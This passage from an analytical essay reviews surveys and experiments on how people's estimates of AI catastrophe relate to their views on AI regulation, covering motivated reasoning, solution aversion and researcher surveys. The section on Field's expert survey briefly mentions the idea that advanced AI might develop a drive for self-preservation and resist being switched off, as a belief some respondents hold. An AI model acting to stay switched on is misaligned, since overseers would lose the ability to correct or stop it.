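- techno-scepticism, or discomfort with new technology and suspicion of its makers.

Adding these outlooks to the statistical model raised the share of variation in support for regulation it accounted for from 8% to 20%. Perceived benefit added little, since the model accounted for 19% without it. Sceptics of technology tended to be less willing to see AI used. Egalitarians were more willing, although they tend to be wary of other new technologies.

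It is hard to say how much these outlooks explain, partly because one of the four statements used to measure techno-scepticism was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees with that has practically expressed a view on AI risk already. The researchers also assumed that outlooks shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, and they acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit the same data.

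Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, studied how such attitudes were related among 1,506 people interviewed in Germany in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others. On their measure, voting intention had an influence of 13.4% on support for legal requirements on AI and 0.0% on the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. The belief that AI will make everyday life easier had an influence of 41% on that fear, which was much more common among people who strongly rejected the belief.

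Fear that AI would become uncontrollable scored only 0.4% as a predictor of support for legal requirements. This is weak evidence against a link between risk and policy, because 90% of respondents wanted such requirements, which left little variation to predict. The fear was more clearly linked to views on whether the EU's AI rules were strict enough. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Surveys that cover only whether AI needs regulation may miss similar differences.

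The arrows in the network don't establish causes. Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance that voting intention could influence views on AI but not the reverse. Their measure also doesn't show direction, because knowing whether someone thinks the rules are too lax helps predict whether that person is afraid, and vice versa.

A person's broader outlook could matter more than any opinion about technology. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans of various religions, and about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. They also asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought humans would soon end the world saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

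Both results are what one would expect from people who work out their preferences from their beliefs. A belief that humans will soon end the world is a high estimate of catastrophe, so it's not surprising that people who hold it want drastic action. This link needn't mean that a common cause, such as a sense of approaching doom, produces both the estimate and the wish for action. People who believe God decides when the world ends have a good reason not to support policies to reduce the risk, since they would expect none to work. Both results cover five kinds of risk together, so the pattern for AI alone could differ.

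### Voters' and experts' estimates of extinction

Only one of the surveys discussed here asked for a probability of human extinction. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. Respondents used a slider with a scale of 0% to 100% to rate the likelihood that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction". The slider started at zero, which may have lowered their estimates. They also rated 17 other risks this way, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. They then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

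Voters rated extinction and other existential risks as more likely than experts did, and were more inclined to slow AI down. This fits the usual pattern, but the groups also differed in many other ways. The experts were on average 12 years younger, came from around the world, and included 99 men and 13 women. In Castelo and Ward's first study, men saw significantly less risk in AI than women did, so sex alone could account for some of the difference between the groups.

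Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether experts are complacent, perhaps because of professional incentives, or whether voters are alarmed by vivid topics such as terrorism. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for signs that professional interests bias people's views of AI in a second sample of 425 students finishing a master's-level AI course, most of whom worked in technology. These students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale. Yet they rated AI-based recommendation systems 0.16 points lower, although the industry earns a lot from them. This is only weak evidence against simple self-interest, because just 12% of the students worked directly in AI.

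Comparing voters with experts also doesn't show whether the voters who gave extinction a high probability were the ones who wanted a pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each person for their party, estimate and preferred pace, and published anonymised data, but their paper doesn't break the answers down this way. The correlation between estimate and preferred pace within each party would be more informative than any of the party gaps above.

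### What a small party gap leaves open

The 7-point gap in the UMass poll makes it unlikely that most Americans simply took their view of AI's threat to humanity from their party. It is much weaker evidence about whether policy preferences influence estimates, because the parties also differed little on policy. If party affects estimates only through policy preferences, then

party gap in estimates = party gap in preferences × effect of preferences on estimates.

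Democrats were 12 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support strict regulation. If supporting regulation made a person 50 points more likely to say that AI threatens humanity, a very large effect, the resulting party gap on that question would be 6 points (0.12 × 50), slightly less than the gap in the poll. A small party gap is therefore compatible with very strong motivated reasoning among supporters and opponents of regulation within each party.

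Opposite influences could also cancel out. Social conservatism might make Republicans more fearful of AI while their dislike of regulation leads them to play down the danger. And expressive responding could raise risk estimates in both parties without producing a gap between them.

Party gaps can change quickly, too. Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among the Republican officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed and from 75% to 84% among the Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. The officials' expectations about specific effects of AI did not change significantly, but the share who expected its overall long-term effect to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Each year's survey used a different sample, so the results can't show whether the officials who became more worried were the ones who changed their minds about regulation.

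The gap could widen again if politicians gave voters a clearer signal. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on how much AI regulation there should be. They differed by 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Donald Trump, with 73% of Democrats saying yes, compared with 8% of Republicans.

Following the same people over time would help show whether beliefs or policy preferences change first. Magistro plans four surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. No existing dataset tracks how these beliefs change. Hers will cover AI's effects on work, wages and prices, but not the risk of catastrophe.

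## Experiments on which way the influence runs

Experiments can show more than surveys about whether risk estimates shape policy views or the reverse, because the experimenter changes one for a random part of the sample and then measures the other. The best-known experiments that change the proposed remedy and measure belief in the problem are about climate change. Most experiments on AI change beliefs about risk and measure policy views.

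### Changing the remedy and measuring the belief

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that Republicans doubt climate science partly because the best-known remedies conflict with their values, and not necessarily because the problem itself is unpleasant to think about. They tested this in one correlational study and three experiments. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, and covered climate change, air pollution that harms the lungs, and violent break-ins.

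In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a proposed remedy, which was either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The remedy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

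The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but the estimate is imprecise. If half the participants were Republicans, between 30 and 47 Republicans read each version of the text. With 30 in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 56 points.

The experiment on break-ins tested people on the other side of politics. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen. So solution aversion is not limited to conservatives or to people who dislike regulation. In the AI debate, an opponent of regulation might play down the risk of extinction. A supporter of a pause might play down the danger that a hostile country will build advanced AI first, because the usual remedy for that is to build faster.

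These experiments compare two remedies with each other, so they don't show whether regulation lowered Republicans' belief in the forecast, the free market raised it, or both. Some Republicans may also have engaged in expressive responding, saying they rejected the forecast to show their opposition to carbon taxes when their beliefs hadn't changed.

We can fairly easily rule out the explanation that readers expected less warming after reading about a carbon tax because they thought it would work. That would be a good reason, but it would apply mainly to Democrats, who tend to favor such taxes, and their answers didn't change.

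### Larger and later tests

*Not My Pandemic* (2021) reports a similar experiment on COVID-19 with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text highlighted government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the text highlighted market-oriented solutions. Only the first result concerns belief in the danger, since a liberal could stop supporting a vaccine policy without thinking the virus less dangerous. The evidence that solution aversion changes beliefs on the left therefore comes mainly from the experiment on break-ins, which had fewer than 200 participants.

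Journalists quickly took up the climate result, and some drew practical lessons from it. According to Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), Andrew Revkin of the New York Times blamed the environmental left for mixing climate science with its preferred policies. Chris Mooney of the Washington Post warned against assuming that praising green technology as a free-market solution "would actually work to depolarize the climate issue".

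Mooney's caution looks justified. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties.

The market-friendly message was probably one of the ten, since Campbell and Kay are among Voelkel's co-authors and the organisers let the researchers behind the original messages revise them. If it was included, its effect must have been far smaller than in 2014. If 40% of the sample were Republicans and the message raised their belief by 33 points without affecting anyone else, the average for the whole sample would have risen by about 13 points, over three times the largest effect in the megastudy.

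The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the megastudy tested each message against a control text, whereas the 2014 experiment tested a market remedy against regulation. Republicans in the megastudy's control group might not have been thinking about regulation. The megastudy is therefore better evidence against a large positive effect of praising the free market than against a large negative effect of mentioning a carbon tax.

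According to an online summary of *A registered report megastudy*, 12 of 90 tests found a statistically significant difference between the parties, when chance alone would produce four or five. But these differences fall far short of an effect that more than doubles the number of Republicans who accept a forecast.

### Judging evidence about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested solution aversion on AI risk by offering people different remedies and comparing their estimates of catastrophe. In the nearest test, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) studied whether Germans interpreted evidence about AI's performance differently depending on their existing views.

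They first asked participants whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, and measured their general attitudes to AI with a longer set of questions. Participants then saw a small table of results and chose which of two procedures had performed better. One version compared how satisfied people were after applying for a parking permit:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
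|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants, but the AI satisfied a higher share of its applicants, 83% compared with 78%, so finding the right answer requires some arithmetic. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels reversed, so that the clerks did better. A comparison group saw neutral labels, "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Attitudes to AI should make no difference in that group, and for this task they didn't.

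Hemesath and Tepe ran the parking task with 1,692 people. A second sample of 2,464 judged the safety of self-driving cars and the accuracy of predictions about whether prisoners would reoffend.

| Task | Correct answers | Influence of general attitudes to AI | Influence of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points more correct when the right answer fitted the person's attitude, and over 20 points fewer when it conflicted | No significant influence |
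| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
| Predicting reoffending | 61% | Strong, but only when the right answer conflicted with the attitude | Up to 15 points fewer correct when the right answer conflicted |

General attitudes to AI influenced the answers in all three tasks, but views on regulation, which are closer to a policy preference, had a clear influence in only one. Measurement may partly explain the difference. Hemesath and Tepe had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers were barely correlated, so they used just one. A single question is a noisier measure than a long scale, and noise makes any influence look weaker.

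These tasks are very different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Each had a right answer that participants could calculate from four numbers, and the stakes were a parking permit or a car's safety record. Someone estimating the risk of extinction has to weigh arguments about systems that don't exist yet. That leaves more room for existing attitudes to affect the estimate, but the experiment can't show how much. It also didn't vary the remedy, so it doesn't test solution aversion.

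### Why biased-looking answers can be rational

The German results have another explanation. Only 52% of answers to the parking question were right, when guessing would have given 50%, so many participants evidently couldn't work out the answer from the table. Those who already thought AI usually performs well might sensibly have chosen the AI for that reason, whether or not they wanted it to win.

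The objection applies to much of the research on motivated reasoning. People with different starting beliefs can judge the same evidence differently without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose a report concludes that AI is dangerous. One reader thought beforehand that this was 90% likely and another thought it 10% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the report's author is an expert who always gets such questions right, and a 50% chance that the author is guessing and says "dangerous" half the time. The probability that the author is an expert, given the report, is

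- 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64% for the first reader;
- 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17% for the second.

Both readers have followed the rules of probability exactly, although the second looks biased because he thinks much less of an author who disagrees with him. The odds each reader gives to AI being dangerous have tripled, which raises the first reader's probability from 90% to 96% and the second's from 10% to 25%.

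The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this problem for research on climate opinion. Conservatives who aren't persuaded by climate scientists may still be trying to reach an accurate conclusion but may regard different evidence as strong, as Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) explain in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related point about experimental design. Randomly giving people welcome or unwelcome evidence doesn't isolate the effect of their politics, because people with different politics also started with different beliefs.

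The objection is much weaker against Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, which compared Republicans who read about regulation with Republicans who read about the free market. If the researchers assigned the two texts at random, both groups had the same beliefs on average beforehand, so different starting beliefs can't explain the gap between them. The gap could still have a rational explanation that doesn't directly involve dislike of regulation. A Republican might take a proposal for a carbon tax as a sign that political opponents wrote the text, and trust its temperature forecast less for that reason.

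The small party differences in the megastudy fit the example of the two readers. People who start far apart can move in the same direction when they get the same information and still end up far apart. A persistent gap between Democrats and Republicans is therefore poor evidence that either side is resisting the facts.

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove the effect of starting beliefs. His participants first answer a factual question with their median guess, the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a participant's median guess for the number of violent break-ins last year is 100,000. The participant then gets a message that the true number is higher, or that it is lower. The message is equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always lies, and the participant has to judge how likely the source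 is to be truthful.

Someone who has no wish for either answer should say 50%. The truthful source says "higher" if the number is above 100,000, which the participant thinks is 50% likely. The lying source says "higher" if the number is below 100,000, which the participant also thinks is 50% likely. So the probability that the source is truthful, given the message "higher", is

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 50%.

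The result is the same whether a person's median guess is 10,000 or a million. If supporters of gun control trust "lower" messages more than "higher" ones, and opponents do the reverse, their starting beliefs can't be the reason. Thaler found that Americans tended to trust the messages that suited their politics, which is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than a disagreement about the quality of a study.

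The test could go wrong if people misreport their median. But a supporter of gun control who reports too low a number should find a "higher" message more believable, so misreporting in this direction would make the test understate the bias. A more serious limit for AI is that the method needs a question with a known answer. It can show whether people distort facts about AI, but experimenters can't use it on the probability of extinction because they don't know the true value.

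### Changing the belief and measuring the policy view

Other experiments test whether beliefs about AI influence policy preferences by giving people information about AI and asking what policies they support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's effects on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects. It also lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology.

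This is the pattern one would expect if people base their policy views on what they think AI will do. But the message could also have affected the policy views directly. Someone who reads a cheerful text about AI may feel better about it in general, and so answer both kinds of question more favorably. To show that the change in belief caused the change in preference, an experimenter would need to rule out this explanation.

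The same problem affects a much larger experiment on AI and jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly gave most participants one of three fictitious statements by a politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
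- The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised to do both.

Of the people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The statements changed the answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Thinks politicians should intervene | Mentions job losses when giving reasons |
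|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Each statement combined a forecast with a promise. Participants who read that jobs would disappear also read that a politician would protect workers, and either part could have made intervention more appealing. The researchers asked what AI would do to total employment before showing the statements, so those answers can't show whether the forecast changed participants' beliefs. Afterwards, they asked participants how likely they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation, and the answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the statements worked by changing beliefs, those beliefs were about the economy as a whole.

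The effect on support for particular policies was harder to explain. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Someone who became more optimistic about AI, and less keen on intervention in general, would not obviously become more favorable to regulating it. Perhaps reading anything about AI made people more willing to tick policies on a list.

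The responses of optimists and pessimists are more informative. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI's effects on work. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. If people were mainly defending their existing views, they should have resisted statements that contradicted those views. The pattern may partly arise because pessimists already worried about jobs and had little room to worry more, but that doesn't explain why the optimistic statement reduced their demand for intervention.

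These effects were gone about two months later, when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys. A preference derived from a new belief should last as long as the belief does, so either the belief faded too or the statements had only changed what was on people's minds.

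Battiston and colleagues also describe a more personal experiment, in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as a tax on automation or AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A general change of mood would probably have affected both, so the result suggests that workers were thinking about which policies would deal with the threat they had just seen.

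Policy views can also change without people feeling more at risk themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment with 1,041 working-age people in the UK. Direct exposure to generative AI increased support for progressive social policy, even though it did not make people feel more at risk and gave them more positive attitudes to the technology.

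### The same change in perceived risk, with different effects

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both steps, from information to perceived risk and from perceived risk to policy attitude. Participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a different policy future. The stories were about either science funding or satellite cybersecurity. The researchers compared them with an ordinary written scenario and an unrelated writing task.

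The personal stories made the risk feel closer than the written scenario did, by almost the same amount in both cases, but their effects on policy attitudes were very different. The table gives the changes in standard deviations.

| Subject | How close the risk felt | Policy attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | +0.38 | +0.54 |

If the stories affected attitudes only by making the risk feel closer, dividing their effect on attitudes by their effect on how close the risk felt would show how strongly closeness affects attitudes. The result would be about 0.4 for science funding and 1.4 for satellites. When the stories were compared with unrelated writing, the contrast was even greater, and the effect on attitudes to science funding was not statistically significant.

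People may already have had firm opinions about science funding but few about satellites. The stories may also have influenced attitudes in another way, such as by teaching people what satellites do. In either case, we can't predict how much an experiment will change people's policy views just from how much it changes their sense of danger. A risk can also come to feel much closer to people without raising their estimate of its probability from, say, 1%.

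### An hour of arguments about extinction

Among these studies of the public, only *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tracked changes in people's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

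About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption kept expectations about future regulation from affecting their answers.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 gave a higher range and 6 a lower one. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 percentage points on average, while those who had heard a great deal moved by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

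People learning from the arguments would probably respond this way, because those who had already heard them had less to learn. But newcomers may also be more open to social pressure from a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate these explanations. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. One of the paper's two authors was also the speaker, although participants answered anonymously.

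The survey's measure of policy views was much weaker. Respondents said whether they agreed that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, a net increase of about 11 people. Only 24 of the 89 respondents did not already strongly agree, so the change was substantial among those who could move up. But the statement mentions no trade-offs or particular measures, so someone could strongly agree with it and still oppose both a pause and regulation.

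Kestin and Soares report that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. They report no such correlation between changes in the estimate and changes in the priority people gave the issue, so the average estimate and the average priority could have risen because of different people. Even if the same people changed both answers, the talk argued that the danger was urgent, so it could have changed each answer separately.

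### Why policy views move less than beliefs

Research on climate change suggests that even a successful attempt to change beliefs has a limited effect on policy views. Rode and colleagues combined 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile. The effect on policy support was smaller than the effect on belief in climate change. Rode and colleagues also cite earlier research that found only a weak link between belief and policy support.

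Cost may explain the difference. Rode and colleagues point out that climate policies usually have costs, whereas believing in climate change has none, so people may become more worried without reaching their threshold for supporting a policy. Still, the weak link between belief and policy support counts against the idea that a higher estimate alone produces support for a drastic remedy.

Messages meant to make people doubt climate change had a stronger effect than messages meant to convince them of it. The same may not be true of messages about AI risk. In a poll that Rode and colleagues quote, about 73% of Americans already believed in global warming, so more people could lose the belief than gain it.

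What people say they support may also differ from what they will pay for. None of the ten messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations to environmental causes, although several increased stated support for policies. The message about scientific consensus had the largest effect on belief, yet it reduced donations by about 4 percentage points, according to the summary of *A registered report megastudy*. Perhaps people saw donations as a poor way to address a problem that governments have to solve. Or some people may have stated support to express a general attitude rather than a preference for the policy, in which case an experiment that measures only survey answers will overstate how far beliefs affect preferences.

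People can also fail to act on an estimate because they find the calculation difficult. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) reports experiments in which 2,072 participants decided how to divide resources among several threats to humanity. Humanity survives only if it survives every threat, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose there are two threats, and the chances of surviving them are 50% and 90%. Overall survival is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If the same money could add five percentage points to either chance, then spending it on

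- the first threat would give 0.55 × 0.9 = 49.5%;
- the second would give 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%.

The money does more good against the likelier disaster, even though the improvement is five points in both cases. Participants responded sensibly to how much difference the money would make to each threat, but they gave too little to the threats that humanity was less likely to survive. They made the same mistake even when the researchers emphasized the survival probabilities. The problem was hypothetical and participants had no obvious political reason to favor one threat over another, so motivated reasoning probably doesn't explain the mistake. If people reason about AI in the same way, those who sincerely believe the risk is high will support less action than their own estimates justify, and the link between estimates and policy preferences will look weaker than if everyone calculated correctly.

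## Whether AI researchers' estimates go with what they want

AI researchers know far more about the technology than participants in most political surveys and experiments, so their policy preferences may follow more closely from what they believe about the danger. But their salaries, grants and reputations also depend on AI, which gives them more reason than most people to believe or say what suits them.

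### Wanting AGI soon and trusting the off switch

Few surveys record both how dangerous researchers think AI is and what they want done about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to record both for 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

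Participants said when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

One statement was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale where 3 is neutral, people who wanted AGI soon only leaned towards agreement, averaging 3.4, while people who would never build AGI clearly disagreed, averaging 1.8. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for a survey of opinions.

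Other answers divided along similar lines. Participants who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that AGI should come soon. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

Several of the six links could produce this pattern. Someone who thinks the off switch will work has less reason to wait, so the belief could produce the preference. The preference could also shape the belief, since people who badly want to see AGI might be too quick to accept that the off switch will work, and people repelled by the project might be too quick to dismiss it. Or people may derive both answers from a general picture of AI, as ordinary software or as something like a new species. Selection probably contributes too,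 because a safety fellowship attracts people who are already worried and want caution.

It is less likely that respondents misstated their estimates to influence policy, since the survey collected no personal information and nobody could expect one survey answer to sway a government. The policies respondents expected probably had little effect on their estimates too, because whether people can switch off an AI depends mostly on the AI.

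Agreement with these statements is also a poor substitute for a probability estimate. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of participants agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if, say, they put the risk at 2%, think 2% is worth worrying about, and often hear people say 20%.

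### Whether unfamiliarity explains the sceptics

Field also tried to change participants' minds. Each person read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction. When participants rated the nine statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

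Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust and that people may get defensive. The sample was too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, final ratings would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to stand out from chance. The American climate experiments that Rode and colleagues combined had an average effect of 0.08. Even if a short text had persuaded AI experts several times as well as a typical climate message, the survey would probably not have detected the effect.

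Because the texts barely changed anyone's beliefs, the experiment also couldn't show whether a change in belief leads people to want AGI later.

Field's preferred explanation for scepticism is that many experts don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

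Learning the arguments may make people worried, and worry may make them want caution. In that case, the first of the six links explains the pattern, and the sceptics are less informed. But worry could just as easily come first, because people who fear AI have a reason to read about it, while people who find the fear silly stop reading. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average, but that doesn't mean sceptics of astrology need to study it.

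The safety researchers also account for part of the gap. Their average scores fit a group of just seven people, and in a group that small, an average of 1.29 on the off switch means none of them agreed with the statement. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, a little over 20% of the other people who knew it agreed, and leaving out the seven shrinks the gap from 26 points to about 19.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation. A sceptic could also argue that worry comes from a lack of technical knowledge, because the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

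### Larger surveys and the people who answer them

The best-known estimates come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. Kestin and Soares report that in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer to one version of the question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority must therefore have given much higher figures. The median among the audience at Kestin and Soares's Harvard talk, before anyone had spoken, was about ten times as high. The question was not quite the same, and AI had advanced since the survey, but much of the difference was probably because people who attend a talk about extinction are unusually worried.

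Critics suspect a milder version of this problem in surveys of researchers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

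When few people answer a survey, differences in who responds can greatly distort the results. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers and 7.5% of the others respond, the survey gets 40 replies from worried researchers and 60 from the rest. The overall response rate is 10%, as in Field's survey, but the share of worried researchers appears to be 40% instead of 20%. If the worried researchers were tired of surveys and the sceptics were eager to correct the record, the survey would understate that share.

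*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a larger survey by researchers with a different outlook, gives a very different impression. It surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues work in a department that studies science and technology in society. They present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks, and they object that AI Impacts is itself focused on existential risk. Each team asked the kind of question that fits its own view of AI. But the answers are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening.

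One group in the same survey went against the usual pattern. The researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, about half of the total, were more likely than those who disagreed to say that existential risk or alignment worried them most (5% compared with 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If fear of catastrophe were the main influence on preferences, the more worried group should have been less likely to want this.

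Perhaps people who take AGI seriously expect both more harm and more benefit from it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. But the people who were worried may not be the same people who favored speed. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 95% named some other worry, and that 95% could account for all the enthusiasm for speed.

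More recent figures suggest that researchers have become keener on restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. More than half of Grace and colleagues' 2024 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but these totals don't show whether the researchers who give high estimates are the ones who want a slowdown. If 55% of researchers give a high estimate and 55% want a slowdown, the share who do both could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. If it were 10%, most researchers with high estimates would not want a slowdown, and everyone with a low estimate would.

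### What each employer's staff believe

If professional interest distorts estimates, people with different employers should give different answers. Field's averages, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), allow a rough comparison.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
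| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded differently to the first three statements than industry staff and academics, whose answers were similar. The 0.3-point difference between those two groups on the first statement could easily be due to chance, since only about 14 people were from industry. Industry staff were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, although their employers would bear the cost of any delay.

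O'Donovan and colleagues' sample included many more company researchers, who were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if people defend their industry. But company researchers were also more likely to say their main worry was job losses (9% compared with 7%) or hype (7% compared with 4%), and many people associate hype with AI companies.

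The copyright question was the one most closely tied to the companies' immediate finances. Among researchers in industry, 43% thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their work, compared with 47% in universities. If self-interest strongly shaped opinions, the gap should have been widest here. But "industry" includes firms that only use AI and would have little to lose from such a rule.

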